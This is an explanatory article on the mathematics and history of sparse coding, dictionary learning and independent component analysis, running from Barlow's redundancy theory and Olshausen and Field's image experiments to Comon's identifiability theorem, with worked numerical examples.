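# Sparse coding and dictionary learning before neural network interpretability

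## Representing data as a sum of a few learned parts

Sparse coding describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger set. The data can be small patches of a photograph, snippets of sound or any other lists of numbers. The set of elements is the dictionary, each element is an atom, and the list of weights for a data point is its code. In dictionary learning, an algorithm also learns the atoms from the data, whereas older methods used atoms that people designed in advance.

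In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) trace the method to statistics and signal processing. Statisticians wanted regression models with few variables, while engineers designed wavelets (short, localised waves at many positions and scales) so that a few of them would add up to a good approximation of a signal. In 1996, the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead learned the dictionary from images. From the 2010s on, researchers applied the method to vectors that neural networks compute, first to word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) and later to the internal activations of language models. The case for doing so rests on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions.

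### The model, and three codes for one point

In symbols the model is

x = Da + e = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₚdₚ + e

Here x is a data point made of m numbers. The columns d₁ to dₚ of the matrix D are the atoms, each also m numbers long. The code a has one coefficient per atom, and e is noise, the part of x that the sum leaves over. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than dimensions (p > m). According to Mairal and colleagues, a typical setting for images has patches of 10 × 10 pixels (m = 100), 256 atoms, and more than 100,000 training patches. They add that dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions often work reasonably well too.

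Two dimensions are enough to see what overcompleteness does. Take three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the data point x = (3, 4). Three atoms in a plane leave one degree of freedom, so infinitely many codes reproduce x exactly. These are three of them:

| Code (a₁, a₂, a₃) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
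| (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 3 | 6 | 3.54 |

The columns on the right give three measures of a code's size. The L0 norm is the number of nonzero coefficients (it is not strictly a norm, because doubling a code leaves it unchanged). The L1 norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the code's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The last code in the table has the smallest L2 norm of all the exact codes for this point, and it uses every atom. The code that uses d₃ alone has the smallest L0 and L1 norms. A sparse code has a small L0 norm or, more loosely, a few large coefficients and the rest near zero.

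Mairal and colleagues explain why an L1 penalty produces zeros by considering the forces on a single coefficient a. Suppose the value b fits the data best, and other values give an error of ½(b − a)². Adding the penalty λ|a| pulls a towards zero with constant strength λ, however small a is, and if |b| is no larger than λ, the coefficient ends at exactly zero. A squared penalty (λ/2)a² pulls with strength λ|a|, which weakens as a shrinks, and the coefficient ends at b/(1 + λ). With b = 1 and λ = 1.5, the first penalty gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. No finite λ makes the second result zero. A larger L1 penalty usually gives a sparser code, but when the atoms are not orthogonal, raising λ occasionally produces more nonzero entries.

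### Two problems: finding the code and finding the dictionary

Much of the literature becomes easier to follow once two tasks are kept apart. In sparse inference the dictionary is fixed and the task is to find the code of a given point, for instance by minimising over a

½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a smaller L1 norm. This version is convex: it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The version with the L0 norm is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently, and practitioners either search greedily or substitute the L1 norm.

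Dictionary learning is the harder task, because D is unknown as well. With the data points as columns of a matrix X and their codes as columns of A, one minimises over both D and A

½‖X − DA‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in A)

with a limit on the length of the atoms. There is a circularity here. A good dictionary is one that allows sparse codes, and nobody can compute the codes without a dictionary. The objective is convex in D when A is fixed and convex in A when D is fixed, which is why many algorithms alternate between the two, but it is not convex in both together. An algorithm can therefore stop at a dictionary that is not the best one. For the typical image setting above, D has 25,600 entries and the codes of 100,000 patches have 25.6 million, all to be found from 10 million pixel values. Without the assumption of sparsity the problem would be hopeless.

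### Principal component analysis and k-means in the same equation

Two much older methods also factor X into a product DA, under other constraints.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be orthogonal and of length 1, and puts no sparsity condition on the codes. It finds the k directions that minimize the squared error, where k cannot exceed the dimension of the data. Inference is trivial because the coefficient on each atom is the inner product of the atom with the (centred) data point, but the code is dense, with nearly every coefficient nonzero for nearly every point.

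Suppose the data in the plane are points scattered about zero along the three lines through d₁, d₂ and d₃, with equal numbers and equal spread on each line. The first principal component is then (0.6, 0.8), which is d₃. The second must be perpendicular to it, so it is (−0.8, 0.6), a direction where no data point lies. Points on the other two lines each get two nonzero coefficients, although the choice of line and one number would describe them fully. PCA uses only the covariances of the data, which are not enough to determine that the points lie on three lines. Mairal and colleagues show the same limitation on real images. The principal components of 400,000 patches from natural photographs look like sine waves, and so do those of patches from a hand-sketched tiger. The waves arise because patch statistics are roughly the same at every position, whatever the picture contains.

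K-means clustering constrains the code so that exactly one coefficient equals 1 and the others equal 0. Each point is therefore approximated by a single atom, the centre of its cluster. As in dictionary learning, the usual algorithm alternates between assigning points to their nearest centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. K-means cannot represent a point as a mixture of atoms. It also cannot scale an atom, so points at distances 2 and 10 from the origin in the same direction need different atoms.

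Sparse coding is between the two: it represents each point with a few active atoms, each with its own coefficient. For the three-line data, three atoms and one nonzero coefficient per point are enough. The equation also describes other methods, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in D or A.

### Order, sign and scale

A small reconstruction error alone does not determine a unique dictionary. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM and codes M⁻¹A give the same product as D and A. The sparsity penalty removes most of this freedom, because mixing coefficients generally turns zeros into nonzero values, but three harmless ambiguities remain.

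The order and signs of the atoms are arbitrary. Renumbering the atoms and their coefficients together leaves the sum unchanged, and −d with coefficient −a contributes the same as d with coefficient a. For p atoms, there are therefore p! × 2ᵖ equivalent dictionaries, which is 48 for the three atoms in the plane. Requiring non-negative coefficients would fix the signs.

Scale needs more care, because multiplying every atom by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the L1 norm to a tenth. Without restrictions on D, an optimisation would keep lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients until the penalty had no effect. Dictionary learning methods prevent this by normalising the atoms, usually by capping their L2 norm at 1. Olshausen and Field's original formulation had no explicit cap, but their algorithm rescaled the atoms as it ran. *Independent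 Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), a tutorial on the related method that looks for statistically independent coefficients, instead fixes the scale by giving every coefficient a variance of 1, which also leaves order and sign undetermined.

In theorems and experiments, recovering the "true" dictionary means recovering it up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. Comparing two learned dictionaries therefore requires matching up their atoms first.

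### How many patterns a code can hold

The usual argument for using a few active atoms, rather than one or all of them, comes from neuroscience and is simplest for units that are either on or off. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at once. Local codes, at one extreme, use one unit per item, like the letter keys on a keyboard. Dense codes, at the other, have about half their units on for any item, like the binary codes for characters in computers. K-means codes are local in this sense and PCA codes are dense, although PCA coefficients are graded rather than on or off.

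With 100 units, a local code, which uses one unit per item, can represent 100 items, while a dense code can represent 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A code with exactly 3 active units can represent 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 items, and one with 10 active units can represent about 17 trillion. Using a few active units per item instead of one therefore provides most of the capacity anyone could use. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that giving every moment of a lifetime its own pattern takes only about 40 extra binary neurons, so the capacity of a dense code in a brain would go largely unused.

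Dense codes have a high capacity but are harder to read. Recognising an item takes only one unit in a local code but may take all of them in a dense code, and the rule that maps dense patterns to the right response is often too complicated for a single layer of weighted sums. A single layer can implement many more such rules if the code is sparse. Reading a code may also mean separating several items that are present at once. Two items with 3 active units each, none shared, switch on 6 units. Those 6 contain 20 different triples, so if every triple stood for an item, 18 absent items would seem to be present. Such "ghosts" (Földiák's word) are rare if only a small share of the triples are in use. Two dense patterns laid over each other usually cannot be separated.

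Földiák also credits sparse codes with good generalisation, since similar items can share units, which local codes do not allow, but this is the weakest part of the case. The review *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that the advantages of sparse coding come with trade-offs, the most troublesome being a lower capacity for generalisation. It also argues that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons could provide the learning speed and memory capacity that others had attributed to sparse coding alone. This dispute is about brains, and for data analysis the counting argument matters less than whether the data arise from a few causes at a time. Földiák and Endres hold that sparseness is not an end in itself. They suggest that looking for sparse components works because an image with millions of pixels has comparatively few causes, such as the objects in view and their positions.

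Sparsity does not guarantee meaning. If the 161,700 triples of active units were assigned to items at random, the code would be exactly as sparse as one in which each unit stood for a property such as "has fur" or "is moving". But as Földiák points out, the overlap between two items' codes shows what the items have in common only when the units stand for properties, and only then can the code describe something new.

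### Whitening and kurtosis

Two statistical tools recur in the early work on learned dictionaries. Whitening is a preparation of the data that removes all correlations between dimensions and gives each dimension a variance of 1. If the centred data have covariance matrix Σ = UΛUᵀ, with the eigenvectors in U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, then the whitened data point is

x̃ = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀx

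After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so PCA can't reveal any further structure, and covariances don't capture any structure that remains. Whitening can also change the learned atoms a great deal, so part of a dictionary's appearance can come from the preprocessing. When Mairal and colleagues ran k-means with 256 centres on 400,000 image patches, the centres were mostly smooth, blurry patterns. On whitened patches, the same algorithm produced small oriented edges and also checkerboards, which they suspect are an artefact, because whitening amplifies the directions in which the data vary least.

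Kurtosis measures how far a distribution is from the Gaussian bell curve. For a variable y with mean zero it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

where E denotes the average. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for most distributions with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, which is the shape that sparse coefficients have. A coefficient that is zero nine times in ten, and otherwise plus or minus √10 with equal chance, has variance 1 and kurtosis 10 − 3 = 7. A uniform distribution with the same variance has kurtosis −1.2.

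Kurtosis has known faults as a measure of sparsity. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few outliers can dominate the estimate, because it depends on fourth powers. Foldiak and Endres doubt that kurtosis suits responses that cannot be negative, such as the firing rates of real neurons. They also show that any measure computed one coefficient at a time can fail on a code whose units all rise and fall together. Each unit may be silent nine times in ten, with a kurtosis of 7, yet whenever one is active they all are, so no single pattern is sparse. Such a code carries only one number per data point, so it reconstructs varied data badly, and the error term in the objective rules it out.

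## Sparse coding of natural images

Work on sparse codes for images grew out of a theory about nerve cells. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy, the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused, while losing little information. In Barlow's simplified nerve, each fibre carries either one impulse or none in each short interval, and a relay can reduce only the average number of impulses. The best code therefore uses few impulses for common messages and reserves patterns with many impulses for rare ones.

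Barlow's example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two others, X and Y, leaving it. Suppose that in 1,000 intervals neither input fires in 850, both fire in 90, A fires alone in 50 and B fires alone in 10. Of the 24 reversible codes, those that use the fewest impulses keep both outputs silent when both inputs are silent, and fire both outputs for the rarest message, B alone. In one of these codes, X fires alone when A fires alone, and Y fires alone when both inputs fire. The outputs then carry 160 impulses, compared with 240 in the inputs, and X fires exactly when A and B differ. A physiologist who tested X against either input by itself would not understand it, and Barlow predicted that real sensory cells would respond to such unexpected features.

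Barlow also noted that the sensory areas of the cortex have far more cells than incoming fibres. More cells can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. He speculated that at the highest level very few active cells out of a million or so, perhaps only one, represent everything an animal senses at a given instant.

Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) kept the claim that a code should make the statistical structure of the world explicit, but dropped the claim that it should be as compact as possible. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area for vision) probably has about a billion neurons, so redundancy must rise between the eye and the cortex rather than fall. A fully compressed code would also make it hard for the brain to count how often a particular event occurs,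 because many units would be active at once and each would take part in many messages. In a simple model that Barlow cites, counting R different inputs reliably takes about R units, although log₂R units are enough to tell them apart. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 units instead of 10.

### Földiák's network of 1990

Földiák turned Barlow's theory into a learning procedure. *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network* (2018) describes the design: every unit receives connections from the input, and every unit inhibits every other. Three rules adjust the network as patterns arrive. Writing x for inputs, y for outputs (all 0 or 1) and p for the desired activity of a unit, with α, β and γ as small learning rates, they are

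change in the weight from input j to unit i = βyᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)

change in the inhibition between units i and j = α(yᵢyⱼ − p²)

change in the threshold of unit i = γ(yᵢ − p)

The first rule is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens connections between units that are active together. It moves the weights qᵢⱼ of an active unit towards the current input. The second rule strengthens the inhibition between two units that fire together more than p² of the time, the rate expected if they were independent. The third raises the threshold of a unit that fires too often, which keeps the code sparse. Each rule uses only quantities available at the connection or unit it changes.

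The Japanese lecture notes on self-organising networks *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005) describe Földiák's two tests. In the first, 64 inputs formed an 8 × 8 grid on which each of the 16 horizontal and vertical lines appeared independently with probability 1/8, and 16 units learned to represent the lines. The second presented 82 printed characters on 120 inputs, each appearing as often as it does in English text. After training, each character activated between 0 and 4 of the 16 output units, and common characters activated fewer units, as Barlow's economy of impulses requires.

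The letter test also gives a measure of redundancy. The characters carry 4.34 bits on average. The 120 input pixels would carry 24.14 bits if they were independent, so more than four-fifths of that figure is redundant. The 16 output units carried 4.22 bits, and would have carried 5.86 if they had been independent. The network had therefore removed most of the redundancy, but it also lost some information, because it used only 48 output patterns for 82 characters. For example, k, B, R and F all received the same pattern.

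### Edges and pairwise statistics

Field argued in 1987 and 1994 that natural scenes have sparse structure, so that a few descriptors from a large set are enough for any one image, with different descriptors active in different images. If he was right, a method that searched for sparse codes should discover those descriptors. The descriptors might also resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light that excites or inhibits the cell. In simple cells, these fields are localised (confined to a small region of the visual field), oriented (made of parallel strips) and bandpass, which means that the cells respond to a limited range of spatial frequencies, usually 1 to 2 octaves wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

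Earlier attempts to derive such fields from images had mostly used principal components, which depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, explain why these attempts had to fail. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at the edge. Pairwise correlations determine the strength of each wave but not its phase, so shifting the phases at random destroys the edge while leaving every correlation unchanged. Pairwise correlations also fail to capture orientation, because it takes at least three points to tell whether marks lie along a line.

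Olshausen and Field demonstrated the point about orientation with a black-and-white image of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then flipped pixels in another image until its statistics nearly matched. The resulting image had no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, which cover a much smaller area but take nine pixels together, the local lines reappeared.

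The principal components of photographs look like waves, and Mairal and colleagues also obtained wave-like components from a sketched tiger. These components are not evidence of edges. Olshausen and Field report in their *Nature* letter, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, that the components of random-phase noise with the same spectrum as natural images look identical. The first few components seem oriented only because each combines a small number of low-frequency waves.

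### The cost and its three penalties

The *Nature* letter set out a cost for a patch x, a dictionary D and a code a. In the notation used so far it is

E = ‖x − Da‖² + λ · Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error, as before. The second generalises the L1 norm to a penalty S on each coefficient. The parameter σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, and all gave qualitatively similar dictionaries. The table compares two codes of the same length with σ = 1, one with all its activity on a single coefficient and one with the activity spread over two.

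| Penalty S(u) | Cost of (2, 0) | Cost of (1.41, 1.41) | Corresponding prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of u | 2 | 2.83 | Laplace (two-sided exponential) |
| log(1 + u²) | 1.61 | 2.20 | Cauchy |
| −exp(−u²) | −1.02 | −0.27 | no standard distribution |
| u², for comparison | 4 | 4 | Gaussian |

All three penalties are lower for the concentrated code, while the squared penalty is the same for both codes. The third comes closest to counting active coefficients. It is −1 for a coefficient of zero and nearly 0 for any large one, so adding 1 per coefficient gives a soft count.

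The logarithmic penalty, which they used for the main experiment, has zero slope at u = 0, so unlike the absolute value, it shrinks small coefficients without making them exactly zero. Its slope divided by u is 2/(1 + u²), which is 1.6 at u = 0.5 and 0.2 at u = 3. Relative to its size, a coefficient of 0.5 therefore shrinks eight times as fast as a coefficient of 3. The resulting codes are sparse only in the looser sense that a few values are large and many are near zero.

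### Settling the code, then changing the atoms

Learning runs in two nested loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and lets the coefficients of one patch settle according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) · S′(aᵢ/σ)

up to constant factors. Here bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the patch, Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of atoms i and j, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. Each coefficient thus receives a drive from the image, loses an amount proportional to the activity of every atom that overlaps with its own, and feels a pull towards zero.

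The three atoms from the previous section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show how the inhibition selects among overlapping atoms. For the patch (3, 4) their drives are 3, 4 and 5. With the absolute-value penalty, whose pull has a constant strength θ (say 0.5), the third coefficient settles at 5 − θ = 4.5. The third atom's overlap of 0.6 with the first then cancels 2.7 of the first atom's drive of 3, leaving 0.3. Its overlap of 0.8 with the second cancels 3.6 of that atom's drive of 4, leaving 0.4. Both remainders are smaller than the pull of 0.5, so the first two coefficients stay at zero. Their atoms match the patch quite well, but the third atom already accounts for the part of the patch they would represent.

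In the outer loop the atoms change by

change in dᵢ = η · average of (x − Da)aᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Each atom moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its own activity at the time. This is again Hebbian learning, applied to the residual instead of the image. Over many patches the procedure arrives at atoms whose codes lose little accuracy when the penalty suppresses their weak coefficients.

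Longer atoms with smaller coefficients reduce the sparsity penalty, so Olshausen and Field also adapted the length of each atom to keep the variance equal across coefficients.

### The most probable code under a sparse prior

The cost has a second reading, as a statement about probabilities. Suppose that nature makes each patch by drawing coefficients independently from a distribution peaked at zero, adding up the atoms with those weights, and adding Gaussian noise of variance s² to every pixel. Then

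p(x | a, D) ∝ exp(−‖x − Da‖² / 2s²)

p(a) ∝ exp(−β · Σ S(aᵢ))

The second line is the prior, the distribution of codes before anyone has seen the patch. By Bayes' rule the probability of a code given the patch is proportional to the product of the two. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2s² gives

‖x − Da‖² + 2s²β · Σ S(aᵢ) + constant

This is the cost E with λ = 2s²β (and σ = 1), so minimising E over the coefficients finds the most probable code. The penalty weight, which had seemed arbitrary, now depends on how noisy the data are and how sharply the prior peaks at zero. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) credits this interpretation to George Harpur and Richard Prager, who had independently developed a nearly identical algorithm.

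On the same view, the best dictionary maximises the average of log p(x | D), where p(x | D) is an integral over all possible codes a. Maximising this average brings the model's distribution of patches as close as possible to the real one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the integral is intractable, and Olshausen shows that the 1996 algorithm in effect replaces it with the single largest value of p(x | a, D)p(a). He justifies this step by assuming that the noise is small and that both factors have one smooth peak. If there are as many atoms as dimensions and no noise, the integral can be computed exactly, and the result is a form of independent component analysis.

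Replacing the integral with its single largest value also makes the atoms grow. The integral depends on how wide a range of codes fits the patch, and that range narrows as the atoms lengthen, but the largest value does not reflect this. Olshausen found that allowing each coefficient some uncertainty, instead of using one best value, adds a term that limits the atoms' length, and he called the original normalisation "rather ad hoc by comparison". In a preliminary trial with uncertain coefficients, he still normalised the atoms, and the solutions did not differ significantly.

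A coefficient drawn from a Laplace or Cauchy prior is never exactly zero, so the model does not assume that most causes are absent from an image. Exact zeros under the Laplace prior come from choosing the most probable code. The prior also treats the coefficients as independent, and Olshausen suspected that no linear code would make them independent for natural images.

### Training on photographs

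Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images whose components they knew. In the first set, the components were single pixels, each active independently with a strength drawn from an exponential distribution. The second set used gratings, which are sparse in frequency instead of position. The third used overlapping, non-orthogonal Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out under a bell-shaped envelope. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases.

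The main experiment used 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. A filter first whitened the images up to a cut-off frequency and suppressed higher frequencies. Without whitening, the squared error would mostly have reflected the low frequencies, where natural images have most of their variance. The dictionary had 192 atoms and each patch had 256 pixels, so the dictionary was not overcomplete relative to the number of pixels, although the filter had lowered the effective dimension of the patches. The program updated the atoms after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

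Nearly all the atoms had become small oriented edges and bars, at many positions and several scales. Only the low-frequency ones spread over most of the patch. The table gives coefficient statistics for the trained atoms and the initial random atoms, at the same penalty weight.

| | Random atoms | Trained atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a coefficient | 4.6 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Kurtosis | 7.0 | 20 |

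With the trained atoms the mean squared error was 10% of the image variance.

The coefficients of the random atoms (first column) had a kurtosis of 7, far above the Gaussian value of zero, even though random atoms have nothing to do with the structure of photographs. The penalty produces peaked distributions whatever the dictionary, so sparse coefficients alone are weak evidence that a dictionary fits its data. The rise from 7 to 20 (second column) is more informative because the penalty was the same in both cases.

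To compare the model with cells, Olshausen and Field measured its receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting a single spot at each position and recording each coefficient. The response depends on inhibition from other atoms and on the penalty, so a receptive field can differ from its atom. The measured fields resembled the atoms but were somewhat smaller. The atoms had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a mean length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and about 2 in simple cells. Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar".

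### More atoms than dimensions

The following year, Olshausen and Field turned to overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). If the atoms are linearly independent and there is no sparsity penalty, each coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. When a dictionary is overcomplete, many codes fit every image, and the penalty favors one that uses only the atoms needed for that image. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other atoms are available to represent the same image.

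In the plane with three atoms, the sparsest code of (3, 0) uses the first atom with coefficient 3, and that of (0, 4) uses the second with coefficient 4. The sparsest code of their sum, (3, 4), uses only the third atom, with coefficient 5, so the first two units don't respond. If the first unit were linear, it would still respond with 3. Olshausen and Field suggested that such effects could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells. They also used the model to predict how units should interact when an animal views natural images. Researchers can test these predictions without comparing the shapes of receptive fields.

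Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, argued on statistical grounds for the extra atoms. An overcomplete dictionary can better approximate the probability density of the data, as in the earlier example of points along three lines in a plane. By Barlow's figures, V1 has some 500 neurons for every fibre in the optic nerves, which is ample for an overcomplete code.

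### Comparing the atoms with cells in visual cortex

The experiment provides good evidence that natural images allow sparse codes made of edges. The resemblance between atoms and typical cells is only limited evidence that V1 uses such a code, because average bandwidths can agree even when whole classes of cells have no matching atoms.

In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) made the comparison cell by cell. He recorded from V1 in anaesthetised macaques while showing rapid sequences of gratings, and reconstructed each receptive field from the gratings that preceded the cell's impulses. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because eye movements might have corrupted them, and fitted a Gabor function to each of the remaining 70. He then summarised each field's shape by the width and length of its envelope, both measured in periods of the wave inside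 it. These numbers do not depend on the field's position, orientation or overall size. Small values mean a round blob, and larger ones mean several elongated strips.

Ringach plotted the cells alongside two sets of learned filters, one that Hans van Hateren and colleagues had obtained by independent component analysis and one from Olshausen's sparse coding. The filters in both sets had more strips per field than the cells did. Neither set contained the blob-like fields common in monkey V1, which are broadly tuned for orientation and respond best to low spatial frequencies.

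Rehn and Sommer replied in 2007 that the mismatch Ringach found came from the form of sparseness. Penalties like those of 1996 limit the average activity of the units, which they called soft sparseness. Their network instead limited the number of active units, which they called hard sparseness. The fields it learned from natural images matched the range of shapes measured in cats and monkeys, including blobs. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) also obtained blobs, ridge-like functions and gratings, and noted the agreement with Rehn and Sommer. In other work, models with four times as many units as pixels learned the same variety with an ordinary L1 penalty, but the results were not compared quantitatively with cells. The mismatch is thus evidence against particular versions of the model more than against sparse coding itself.

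Neither reply explained how the cortex could carry out the algorithm. In the 1996 model, the inhibition between two units must equal the overlap of their atoms, and updating an atom requires a residual that depends on every active unit. In 2011, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese addressed this with a network of spiking neurons whose connections change using only locally available signals. Their learning rules closely resemble Földiák's, and the receptive fields learned from natural images again covered the diversity of shapes in macaque V1.

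A count of active units, a larger dictionary and a spiking network with local rules can all produce the right shapes, so producing them is weak evidence about which mechanism V1 uses. The modellers also already had Ringach's measurements when they built the later models. Stronger evidence would have to come from responses to new natural images, where the models predict particular interactions between cells.

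V1 was poorly understood by that test when Olshausen and Field reviewed it in 2005. They estimated that recordings had characterised about 40% of its cells, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in responses under natural conditions. Multiplying these figures leaves roughly 85% of what V1 does unexplained. The unrecorded cells matter for sparse coding because electrodes are most likely to miss cells that rarely fire. In 2001 Barlow thought it just possible that the cortex held a large reserve of such cells, but he saw no convincing evidence for it. Recordings from unanaesthetised animals had also raised estimates of how often cortical neurons fire by then.

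## Independent components and how they differ from sparse codes

Independent component analysis (ICA) grew out of an engineering problem called blind source separation. Two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. Leaving out echoes and delays, the recordings at any instant are

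x₁ = D₁₁a₁ + D₁₂a₂

x₂ = D₂₁a₁ + D₂₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the voices. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone, without knowing the weights. This is the model x = Da again, with no noise and exactly as many atoms as dimensions. In this literature D is the mixing matrix and the coefficients are the sources. Anyone who knew D could simply invert it, so the whole difficulty lies in finding D.

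Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten approached the problem in the 1980s with a network in which each output inhibits the others. The outputs satisfy u = x − Vu, where V holds the strengths of the inhibition, so u = (I + V)⁻¹x. Suppose the first speaker's signal reaches the two microphones with weights 1 and 0.4, and the second's with weights 0.5 and 1. If the second output inhibits the first with strength 0.5, and the first inhibits the second with strength 0.4, the network recovers both signals exactly.

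The network learns these strengths by changing each one in proportion to f(uᵢ)g(uⱼ), where f and g are different nonlinear functions, such as a cube and an arctangent. When the outputs are independent and symmetric about zero, this product averages to zero and learning stops. The functions are nonlinear because the plain product uᵢuⱼ would average to zero once the outputs were uncorrelated, and uncorrelated outputs can still be mixtures.

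### What whitening leaves undetermined

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Being uncorrelated is a much weaker condition. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair (y₁, y₂) that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The covariance is zero, but whenever one variable is nonzero the other must be zero. The average of y₁²y₂² is 0, but it would be ¼ if the variables were independent.

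Whitening removes all correlations and simplifies the mixture. If the sources have variance 1 and x̃ is the whitened data point, then x̃ = Qa for some matrix Q. Because both x̃ and a have the identity as their covariance matrix, QQᵀ = I, so the unknown mixture is now a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A general n × n matrix has n² free entries and an orthogonal one has n(n − 1)/2, so whitening removes about half the unknowns. For two microphones, a single angle remains. For image patches of 144 pixels, 10,296 of the original 20,736 unknowns remain.

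Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this with two uniformly distributed sources, whose joint values fill a square. The mixing matrix with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) turns the square into a parallelogram with edges along those columns. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but rotated by an unknown angle that can be found from the square's corners.

The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1 is proportional to exp(−(a₁² + a₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the sources leaves this distribution unchanged, so the angle of rotation can't be recovered from the data, however many samples there are.

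Mutual information, which is zero exactly when variables are independent, makes the role of the Gaussian precise. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* shows that under linear transformations it splits into two terms, one for the correlation of the outputs and one for their non-Gaussianity. For whitened data the correlation term is zero and stays zero under rotation, which leaves

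mutual information = constant − Σ J(yᵢ)

Here J is the negentropy, which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of the variable. Making whitened outputs as independent as possible therefore means making them as non-Gaussian as possible.

### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between its outputs. He presented it as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to the second order. He also established when the solution is unique. Suppose x = Da, where D is square and invertible and the entries of a are independent, non-constant sources. Then the distribution of x determines D, up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

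The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2026) present it alongside Comon's result in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. If another matrix also turned the data into independent outputs, each output would be a weighted sum of the true sources, and a non-Gaussian source could appear in only one of them. A single Gaussian source could not appear in two outputs either, because nothing else in those outputs could cancel the correlation it would create. Each output therefore contains exactly one source.

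The cancellation is possible with two Gaussian sources. If a₁ and a₂ are independent Gaussians of variance 1, then (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 are too, so we can't tell from the data which pair is the original sources. The columns of D that belong to non-Gaussian sources are still unique. Comon's theorem also holds when there are fewer sources than microphones, provided D has full rank. It assumes that the whole distribution of x is known, and doesn't give the number of samples an algorithm needs.

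### Finding the angle with kurtosis

Kurtosis turns the search for non-Gaussian outputs into a simple calculation. Take two independent, whitened sources that each have excess kurtosis 3, the value for a Laplace distribution, and look at the output in a direction at angle θ to the first source:

y = a₁cos θ + a₂sin θ

Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴, and the kurtoses of independent variables add. The output therefore has kurtosis

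kurt(y) = 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The kurtosis is 3 at 0 and 90 degrees, where the output is one of the sources. It falls to 1.88 at 30 degrees and to 1.5 at 45 degrees, where the sources are mixed equally. An equal mixture of n such sources has kurtosis 3/n, which is consistent with the central limit theorem, since sums of many independent variables approach a Gaussian. For two uniform sources, the same formula gives −1.2 at the true axes and −0.6 halfway between them, so a general method has to maximise the absolute value of the kurtosis.

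The calculation needs independent sources, and peaked distributions alone are not enough. Suppose each source is Gaussian noise multiplied by a loudness that varies over time, and both sources share that loudness. If the squared loudness has mean 1 and variance 1, each source has kurtosis 3, but so does the output at every other angle, so all directions look equally sparse.

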